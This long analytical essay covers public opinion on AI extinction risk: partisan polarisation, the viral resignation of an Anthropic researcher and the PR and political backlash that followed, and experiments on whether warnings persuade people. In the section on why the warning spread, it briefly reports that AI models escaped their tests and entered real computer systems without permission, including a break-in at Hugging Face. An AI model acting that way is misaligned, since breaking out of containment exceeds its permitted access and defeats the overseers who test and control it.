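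Party cues can affect people's factual beliefs as well as what they want governments to do. In *Partisan Elites as Culprits?*, Bisgaard and Slothuus (2018) combined a panel study with a randomised experiment and found that messages from party leaders substantially changed how their supporters saw the economy. A leader could therefore change whether supporters think AI is dangerous, as well as whether they want a pause.

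No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people where their party's leader stands changes their belief in warnings of extinction from AI. The nearest work, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), found that chatbots persuade people less when people think the chatbots are politically biased. This suggests that people can see AI itself as partisan, but it doesn't show how voters react to warnings about it.

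A political cue also can only influence people who hear it. *Trump and AI* found that in mid-September 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. When asked whether he puts innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know. Most Republicans therefore either hadn't heard that Trump cared more about innovation or had heard the opposite. Trump has since dismissed the danger as a "hoax", and some in his own party have objected, so later polls may show a stronger effect.

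### Could AI become another climate change?

Climate change was once less partisan. In his 1988 presidential campaign, the Republican George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and in 2008 the Republican nominee, John McCain, supported a limit on emissions. In Gallup polls analyzed by Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011), Democrats were roughly ten points more likely than Republicans in 2001 to say that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2010 the gap was roughly forty points.

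Republican scepticism about climate change is usually attributed to industry-funded campaigns of doubt. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula added another explanation in *Party Cues in the News* (2021). They found that Democratic politicians appeared in news about climate change more often than Republican ones, and that Republican scepticism tended to follow the Democrats' messages. On this account, many Republicans turned against the issue because they kept hearing about it from people they disliked. How such divisions form is still unsettled. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) describes a similar dispute over vaccines, where party differences grew sharply during the 2010s.

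Some of the same conditions exist for AI. Fear of catastrophe naturally leads to demands for regulation, which Republicans generally like less than Democrats do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found this difference among local policymakers in both 2022 and 2023, though by 2023 a majority of the Republicans had come to support regulating AI. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study in which people's beliefs about AI's economic effects followed existing political divides in North America. The researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

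The people giving the warning come from both the left and the right. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, has made a video about the danger with an AI safety researcher. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations, both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Nate Soares has given an interview on Bannon's programme, *War Room*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed federal testing of advanced systems.

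A coalition like this makes the kind of backlash Merkley and Stecula describe less likely, because a Republican who distrusts Sanders can hear the same warning from Bannon. But its members want different things. Sanders talks about workers and billionaires, while a speaker at the 2025 National Conservatism conference said superhuman AI would ruin marriage and religion as well as work, and presented its developers as enemies of conservative values. That argument suits an audience already worried about moral decline, but it may put off liberals, just as attacking billionaires may put off conservatives.

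People also agree more easily about a danger than about a law. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how politicians define the problem, which policies they prefer, which interest groups take part, and which policy area the issue ends up in. Describing AI risk as a threat from China will attract different allies from describing it as corporate recklessness, even if the underlying fear is the same.

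So far, polls on AI match only half of the pattern seen with climate change. Between 2001 and 2010, Democrats became more convinced that global warming had begun and Republicans became less convinced. Liberals have become more worried about AI, but conservatives' level of concern has not changed. If opinion on AI is following the same pattern, conservatives' concern should fall well below 44% as more Democratic politicians take up the warning and more Republicans learn that Trump rejects it.

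## What happened when an insider's warning reached more than a hundred million views?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, colleagues confirmed the central point of his warning, that people who build AI think it could kill everyone. Within a week, President Trump had called such fears a hoax. Ten days after that, a news site reported that a public relations firm had been booking Coxon's interviews. The report raises doubts about how open he was about this help, but it doesn't show that he was insincere. Public attention to AI jumped that month, but too much else happened to credit the jump to him alone.

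### The first week

Coxon, then 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large collection of text. On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

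As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the rest of Coxon's argument was more specific. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also said that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems, and that he was leaving the industry altogether.

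According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably smaller, because X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo reported 169 million views by 13 September. Twelve days later Johnston put the total at 173 million, so nearly all the views came in the first five days.

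Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Dario Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", though he planned to keep building.

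People soon became suspicious of the warnings. On 10 September, the conservative site Legal Insurrection published Stauffer's *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (2026), whose headline linked the warnings to a push for new regulation. The same week, David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to election season and growing competition from open-source AI, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

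By 15 September, the word "psyop" was being used broadly. *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, a PJ Media column (Pinsker, 2026), applied it to both "AI doomerism" and the Democrat Gavin Newsom's manoeuvres before the 2028 presidential election. If the word covers ordinary political ambition, calling the warning a psyop is little evidence that anybody secretly organised it.

Elon Musk also called the warning a psyop. Yet Johnston lists him with Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the company heads who endorsed developing ways to "pace" the most advanced AI. These positions are compatible, since a manipulative campaign could still recommend a sensible policy. But people who saw only the word "psyop" would probably have guessed that he opposed the policy.

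### Why this warning spread

Coxon's warning largely repeated what prominent people had said in *Superintelligence* and the 2023 extinction statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had already lost well-known staff over safety. "Whistleblower", the word many outlets used, is a poor description of him, since he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

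Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in 2024 and publicly criticised the company's priorities. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's, which implies that Leike's had about 6 million. Leike was more senior than Coxon and knew far more about AI safety, so expertise can't explain the difference.

Coxon attributes the attention to timing. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. A reader who had just seen that news had a concrete reason to listen to someone from either company. This fits the focus groups in which conservatives dismissed warnings from technology executives but took the break-in at Hugging Face seriously.

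Coxon evidently planned for publicity, since he gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and this may also have helped. He had a Wikipedia article within a day, and Gizmodo notes that the singer Sheryl Crow was among those he frightened. Once millions of people had seen the thread, the press covered its popularity, which brought it to more people. Two resignations are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

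The attention gave Coxon access to lawmakers. The British Parliament invited him to give evidence, according to Koopman's *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning called to UK* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify in New York on 5 October alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies. The City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear while the city considered a package of AI bills.

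### What he knew

Coxon had worked in the industry for three years, nearly all of them at OpenAI. Stauffer says Coxon had been at Anthropic for six weeks, while Gizmodo, citing Business Insider, says a matter of months. The headline on Fortune's copy of the Associated Press story wrongly referred to what he saw in three years "at the lab". A reader who thought he had spent the three years at Anthropic could reasonably feel misled on learning the true figure, although Coxon had said plainly that they covered both companies.

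How much this matters depends on which of his statements is in question. Six weeks is probably enough to learn what colleagues say about extinction, and nearly three years at OpenAI is plenty. But six weeks gives him little basis for judging whether Anthropic's safety work is adequate, and no amount of time at either company would let him observe whether a future system will escape human control. His job was also to make models more capable, so he would know more about the pace of progress than about how to control the resulting models.

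The best evidence in Coxon's favour is that his colleagues agreed with him when they could have contradicted him. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for the problem it was founded to solve, while he still worked there and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. More than a thousand AI company employees had also signed the July statement on slowing the race, two months before Coxon resigned. That was too early for a publicist working for him in September to have arranged it, though the statement didn't mention extinction.

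Coxon and Hubinger gave slightly different time frames. Coxon said that AI's builders think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, or about 2030. Hubinger put the risk above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to about 2036. paddo's summary misstates Hubinger's estimate as over 10% "this decade", which is much more alarming.

The same blogger argues that if the chief executive agrees with the whistleblower, "the disagreement was never about the facts". That is true only of the disagreement between the two men, and perhaps not entirely, since Amodei didn't say he agreed with everything. Yann LeCun disputes the facts, and two people from one company can make the same mistake. Coxon also appealed to the chief executives' authority when the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting". He called the label "kind of insane", because anyone could look up what the companies'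 chief executives had said. That is a good answer to the charge that his opinion is fringe, but it won't persuade people who think the chief executives are advertising.

### What he stood to gain

Coxon said his fears were not a "marketing stunt". On 9 September he told Axios that he would not profit if his warning raised Anthropic's value. He had left before any of his shares vested (became fully his).

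This answers the suspicion that he was talking up his own investment in Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence that he made a sacrifice. Companies usually make new employees wait before they own any shares, and Coxon had only recently begun that wait. He gave up a well-paid job and the chance to earn shares. Experiments on testimony against self-interest suggest that such a loss makes a speaker more convincing, but a viewer who thought he had handed back a fortune would be mistaken.

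He worked at OpenAI for nearly three years, normally long enough to earn shares, and his answer about Anthropic doesn't cover those. If he kept OpenAI shares, it isn't obvious whether his warning would raise or lower their value. Talk of superhuman machines might excite investors, as critics of the "sales pitch" argue. But a pause or a ban on superintelligence would probably make the shares worth much less, and he had accused the company of recklessness just as it was preparing to go public.

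Coxon may also benefit from his fame. He told an interviewer that he might next write independent commentary like *AI 2027*, or work for an auditing or regulatory body if the worst doesn't happen. Gizmodo observes that he will have more choices than he did before the thread. A critic could add that new regulation would create the kind of auditing job he described. These prospects seem an unlikely reason to leave Anthropic, where he already had a good career, but they could affect what he says from now on.

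### The public relations report

On 24 September the publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI-risk advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. SmokingJoe (2026) copied Pirate Wires' announcement to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. The announcement cites unnamed sources and notes that Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any third-party organisations.

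One of the sources, whom Pirate Wires describes as having direct knowledge, made the more serious allegation that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for interviews timed to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm knew about the resignation in advance and treated it as an opportunity.

The next day RedState, another conservative outlet, published Smith's (2026) *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*. "Receipts" is slang for proof, but testimony from unnamed sources is weaker than proof. Still, reporters often rely on such sources, and an invented business relationship is easy to expose. The basic claim, that the firm booked interviews, is plausible because someone whose posts have just reached 100 million views will get more requests than one person can answer.

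The most important point still in dispute is when the firm began work. Coxon made his denial while the thread was spreading, so he and Pirate Wires could both be right if he took on the firm afterwards. They can't both be right if DEY. was arranging interviews before 8 September, unless he used "third-party organisations" to mean campaign groups and not publicists. It also matters who paid the firm, because payment by a group that wants AI development stopped would look very different from payment by Coxon himself.

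Even if the account least favourable to Coxon is true, much of his warning would be unaffected. Advocates with a publicist can still be sincere, and the publicist did not write Hubinger's reply. But it would damage Coxon's reputation for candour. In the research on sponsored content, people minded a paid message much more when they learned about the payment late, and a viewer who had thought Coxon was an employee acting alone would be in that position. He could have avoided most of the problem by saying on the first day who was helping him.

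Pirate Wires argues that the public should know who is behind a warning that is influencing how the country regulates AI. That is fair, and the public should know just as much about the people attacking the warning.

### Trump calls it a hoax

On Monday 14 September Trump published a series of posts about AI on Truth Social. Basu reports that he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking panic, and grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a call from Trump on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Trump assured thousands of investors and executives over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

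Trump's posts combined all three disputes about AI risk. He denied the claim by calling it a "hoax", attacked the people who make it by alleging a "conspiracy", and rejected the policy with the line about a strong president. He gave a substantive argument only against the policy, saying that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. That could be right even if the danger is real. When he rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace, he had also conceded that the country could add guardrails, which would be odd if he thought the danger was a hoax.

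Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. Many people would count this in the executives' favour, because they seem to be speaking against their own interest. Someone already sure the danger is invented has to look for a hidden motive, and Sacks's remark about open-source AI suggests that expensive rules might protect Anthropic and OpenAI from developers who give their models away. That motive fits the companies better than it fits an employee who has just left them.

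Some Republican lawmakers objected to Trump's position, and others on the right had backed controls on AI before he spoke. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed federal testing of advanced systems a year earlier, and Steve Bannon had signed a call to ban superintelligence. Most Trump voters also saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity in Politico's September poll, which overlapped with the posts. Few of them had probably heard Trump's view by then, so the poll is better evidence of what they thought beforehand than of whether they followed him.

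### Who led the backlash?

Johnston spent several weeks trying to find out whether the attacks on AI-risk advocates came from ordinary sceptics or from a coordinated campaign. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that were spreading the attacks, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Four of them were:

- Effective altruism is a "doomer cult".
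- AI safety belongs to the "woke left".
- METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, is not a trustworthy evaluator.
- Existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

The first three concern the advocates and their allies, but the fourth is a policy argument that companies will be careful if they have to pay for the harm they cause. This argument is stronger for ordinary accidents than for a catastrophe that costs more than any company owns or leaves nobody to sue.

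All nine had circulated before, and each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared at about the same time, and Johnston thinks it explains the sudden interest in METR. For example, the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, objects in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

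Neither objection bears on whether METR's tests are accurate. But the article also raises a more reasonable concern. Some proposals would require AI companies to admit outside evaluators, which would give them power over an important industry. Even if the danger is as large as METR thinks, voters have good reason to ask who would choose these evaluators and what the evaluators believe.

According to Johnston, an overlapping group of accounts wrote or amplified much of the criticism. The group included people tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. The White House itself reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

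Johnston has better evidence that the others share interests than that they coordinated. A planned campaign would produce a spike after 8 September, but so would many people reacting separately to the biggest AI story of the year. Shared instructions, identical wording or payments would distinguish a campaign from separate reactions, and investigators found some evidence of that kind in the separate case of the Nvidia articles.

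Johnston found the accounts by searching for people who were promoting the attacks, so he can show that many prominent attackers had ties to the industry, but not what share of all criticism came from them. A similar search for accounts praising Coxon would presumably turn up many people who work for AI safety groups or depend on the same donors. Johnston himself campaigns on AI companies' conduct, which gives him a reason to look harder at one side.

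Some of the most frequent posters, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties. On the left, Jim Stewartson dismissed the fears as industry hype. Lorenz does not easily fit any theory that critics are working for AI companies, since that spring she had exposed an undisclosed influencer campaign by an industry-backed group.

### Did the public change its mind?

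The clearest sign of a change is the rise in the salience of AI. Johnston reports that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, found it rose more in one week of September than in the previous year.

That comparison doesn't show how many voters consider AI important. In The Argument's poll in early summer, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. If salience had risen by two points over the year, a three-point jump would make the statement true but still leave AI far behind the cost of living. A week is also too short to show whether the increase lasted after news coverage faded. That would require repeating the same question through October, November and December.

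Opinions about AI changed less evenly. About the same share of Americans said AI was developing too fast before and after the resignation, while the September rise in concern about extinction was mainly among liberals. Johnston writes that a "preference cascade" had begun, in which people who already held a view privately started to express it once they saw others doing so. That would explain why attention rose so much faster than agreement, and why company heads spoke up within days even though their employees had gone public in July.

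It is impossible to say how much of this Coxon caused, because within ten days of his resignation Amodei published his essay, Trump attacked the whole idea, and OpenAI disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) covered those cases and included an interview with Coxon in a single segment on 17 September, so even a viewer who became worried that evening might not know whether the cases or the interview was responsible.

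Coxon's case is also well known because it was so unusual. Any prediction about the effect of the next resignation should take into account the ones that few people noticed. Even Leike's, which was widely reported, reached only a small fraction of Coxon's audience.

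## Do warnings about extinction change people's minds?

Warnings about extinction usually make people rate the danger somewhat higher immediately afterwards. The increases are mostly small, or they come from studies with no control group. No published study appears to have tested whether the effect lasts for weeks, and there is little evidence about committed sceptics. In the largest randomised experiments, stories about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about the harm AI does now.

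### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spent 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone's survival. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

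*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an anonymous survey that people answered before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

Those two figures make the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could hardly move by less than a whole range. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

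People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The simplest explanation is that newcomers had more to learn. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just learned a lot may have rated their earlier knowledge lower. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it is not evidence that experts react against the argument.

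The audience was also far from typical. Even before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from social pressure to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the result overstates the effect.

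Kestin and Soares wrote the paper together, so Soares helped evaluate his own talk. They acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt social pressure. People's confidence in their estimates rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and Kestin and Soares treat this as a sign that people really changed their minds. It is a weak sign, because someone who wanted to please the speaker could also report more confidence.

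### Articles, videos and a placebo

The Existential Risk Observatory found a rise of similar size in 2023. It ran ten surveys of 50 people, who each saw an article or video about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, by 4.8 points on average.

This is the most direct evidence that video persuades people better than text on this subject, but it's not strong. The videos and articles differed in speaker, argument and length, and one reader who clicked through them thought longer items had larger effects. The tests had no control group and didn't measure how long the change lasted.

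A newer experiment measured beliefs related to extinction, but not beliefs about extinction itself. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it mostly didn't. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles, including a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

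The 97 Doomsday readers in the analysis became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society. They also lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe. The results were inconclusive on whether they changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to the extinction argument.

Only the answer about society is straightforward to interpret. For safety testing and loss of control, participants answered different questions before and after reading, so the change in questions could have created a difference or hidden one. Another 718 participants read neutral texts about AI and answered the same surveys. Comparing the Doomsday readers with this group would have dealt with the problem, but Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

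In the poll reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short texts, and estimated it again. Ten of the texts argued for this danger. The eleventh, a placebo, had the same introduction, which promised an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

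The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Across the poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The placebo, an argument about music, was among the worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts as a reason to fear AI, so their ratings of the other arguments don't mean much.

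AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and it had only about 45 people per text, too few to rank the texts reliably. People who entered their answers with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Some of the change in any before-and-after test may also be noise.

### From a survey to a feed

Participants often guess what a researcher hopes to find and try to be helpful. This could easily have happened in a pilot study by Wilson. A hundred Americans spent an average of about three minutes reading one of four short texts about AI risk, then chose an answer describing how it had affected their concern. Seventy-nine percent said their concern had increased.

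People could infer from the question that the text was supposed to affect them. Wilson didn't measure their concern beforehand, so he had no baseline to check their answers against. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, who had an extra reason to be encouraging. The study therefore can't establish whether the warning worried people, only that they will say it did.

Asking people the same question before and after a warning is better, but it still doesn't show how their answers would have changed without the warning. People may change their answer because they have thought about the question for longer, or because being asked twice suggests that they should. A control group that sees something unrelated can help to measure this. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered plan for a randomised experiment of this kind, with 1,500 people and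 three videos, one of them a control about an unrelated idea in economics. But the other two videos are about technology and work, not extinction, and the registration contains no results.

Survey participants are also much more attentive than people scrolling through a feed, who can leave a TikTok video after two seconds. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50, made copying the text difficult, and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

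Research on other subjects suggests that persuasion outside a survey can have very little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, found that an AI assistant arguing one side of the debate over a universal basic income barely changed people's views. Effects also fade over time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 within five to ten months.

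A worked example shows the combined effect these problems can have. It starts with the 6.8-point rise found by the Existential Risk Observatory. The share left after a month is borrowed from the research on AI conversations, and the other numbers are assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Average rise that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the before-and-after result | None | 6.8 points |
| Subtract the rise that a placebo would cause | 2 points | 4.8 points |
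| Average over everyone who sees the video in a feed | One in ten watches it properly; the rest don't change | 0.48 points |
| Wait a month | 40% of the effect remains | 0.19 points |

A survey participant's estimate rises from 13.5% to 20.3%, but the average among everyone offered the video rises from 13.5% to about 13.7%. Both figures could be correct because they describe different groups. An ordinary opinion poll could not detect the second increase, which is about 0.2 percentage points.

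The real figure could be higher or lower. People who choose to watch may be more open to the argument than paid participants, or they may already agree with it and so have less reason to change their views. Repeated warnings could add up, and viewers might persuade their friends. A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people. If one viewer in ten thousand becomes a campaigner, the average belief will barely change, but the video may still matter politically.

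*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not reliably the ones that got the most people to sign it. Testing whether a warning changes viewers' beliefs therefore can't show whether it gets them to act. Someone who wants viewers to write to a politician would have to measure whether they do.

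### What kind of warning works best?

Telling people that experts are worried is a common way to argue for AI risk, but it did worst of the arguments in AI Impacts' poll. One reader suggested that some participants may have lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction because the experts were less worried than they were. Participants read that experts put the chance at around 5%, while their own initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

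If so, these participants trusted the experts and learned something from them. The same sentence could raise the estimate of someone who started at zero. This is a guess about one result in a small poll, but it is a good reason to consider what an audience already believes before quoting a number to them.

Most participants in Engagious's focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face break-in. That makes it more likely that the news itself affected the conservatives who had dismissed warnings from technology executives. Engagious had planned to start with familiar problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and use the credibility this gained to introduce the risk of catastrophe, but it had not expected to need a real example as well.

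The second script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Engagious thinks the films gave them a familiar reference point. The firm's summary doesn't give the number of participants or their scores, so the groups are much more useful for learning how people talk about a message than for measuring its effect.

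Engagious also tested an optimistic script. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and they didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem. People can therefore be sceptical of large claims about AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

Vivid stories seem to work better than statistics, at least for harms other than extinction. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about facial recognition errors, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it more than statistical versions. The most compelling story was about an imagined victim of a nerve agent designed by AI.

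This is hard to apply to extinction, which has no victims yet. A writer can invent one, as in the nerve-agent story, but a more detailed story about the future also gives a sceptic more to find implausible. One reader of Ward's results objected that being too specific about extinction seems to backfire, but the reader offered no data and the experiment didn't test the claim.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of 18 messages on six themes. Participants saw four messages at a time and repeatedly picked the ones they found most and least compelling. Jobs and children did best overall and extinction did worst, though extinction came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

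This method forces people to choose between messages, which makes it good for ranking them. But some message has to come last even if all 18 increase concern, so the ranking doesn't show that warnings of extinction fail, or that a campaign about jobs would make anyone more worried about extinction. A campaigner who wants support for AI regulation in general has good reason to prefer the messages about jobs, but one who wants people to believe in the extinction risk can't learn much from this test.

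### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' complaint that warnings of existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms. It reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, which were all about catastrophic risks, all about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines.

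Headlines about AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the border of statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In the first experiment, the same kind of headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing present harms. People also considered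 present harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

This is the strongest experimental evidence on any AI-risk message, because the experiments used large samples, random assignment and preregistered hypotheses. But the control group read nothing, so part of the effect could come simply from reading about AI. Participants also answered right after reading, so the experiments can't show how months of extinction headlines would affect people.

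They also tested only one version of the complaint. People answering a survey can rate every harm ten out of ten, but newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, so they have to choose between issues. Critics who worry about what editors, funders and ministers prioritize can accept the result and still object, though they would need different evidence to support their objection.

### Sceptics and backfire

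Much of the evidence that warnings work comes from people who hadn't thought much about the subject, and they aren't the same as sceptics. At Harvard, people who knew little about the argument started with much the same estimates as people who knew a lot. Those who started with low estimates were not clearly harder to persuade than the rest. But a sceptic who spends an evening listening to Soares is probably more open-minded than one who calls him a cult leader on X.

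Some people accept that AI could cause extinction but disagree that preventing it should be a priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at responses to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which 59% of people agreed with and 26% disagreed with. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems matter more, especially climate change. A frightening video about an AI takeover wouldn't necessarily answer that objection, because someone could accept that the danger is real and still want governments to deal with the climate first.

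The best test of a sceptical audience used AI experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 43% of 111 experts began by agreeing that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Severin Field, who ran the survey, randomly gave each participant one of four readings. They were:

- the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem;
- an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies;
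- a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention existential risk, as a baseline.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The vivid scenario and the baseline article produced similar responses. Experts found Russell's text the most convincing, but the differences were too small to be reliable. When asked what was wrong with their reading, one expert replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

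Field suggests that the experts hold stable worldviews that a short text doesn't change. That may be true, but only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per reading, so the survey would have missed a modest effect. A page or two is also not much reading for someone who has worked in the field for years. No randomised experiment appears to have recruited members of the public who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI and tested what changes their minds.

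In theory, some warnings could backfire. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research suggesting that people who are reminded of death cling to their existing worldview and reject the message. But its own test didn't measure beliefs before and after, so it can't show whether this happens with AI. In the studies that did measure belief in catastrophe, average estimates mostly rose or stayed about the same after a warning.

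The clearest exception is an early round of the poll by AI Impacts, in which counterarguments appeared below each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall.

A poll of forty people is too small to be conclusive, but the result is plausible, and it suggests that the counterarguments, not the warning, lowered people's estimates. A YouTube viewer who watches a video and then reads critics in the comments is in a similar position. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but its estimates rose, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. One reader of the poll proposed testing this by adding a reply to each counterargument.

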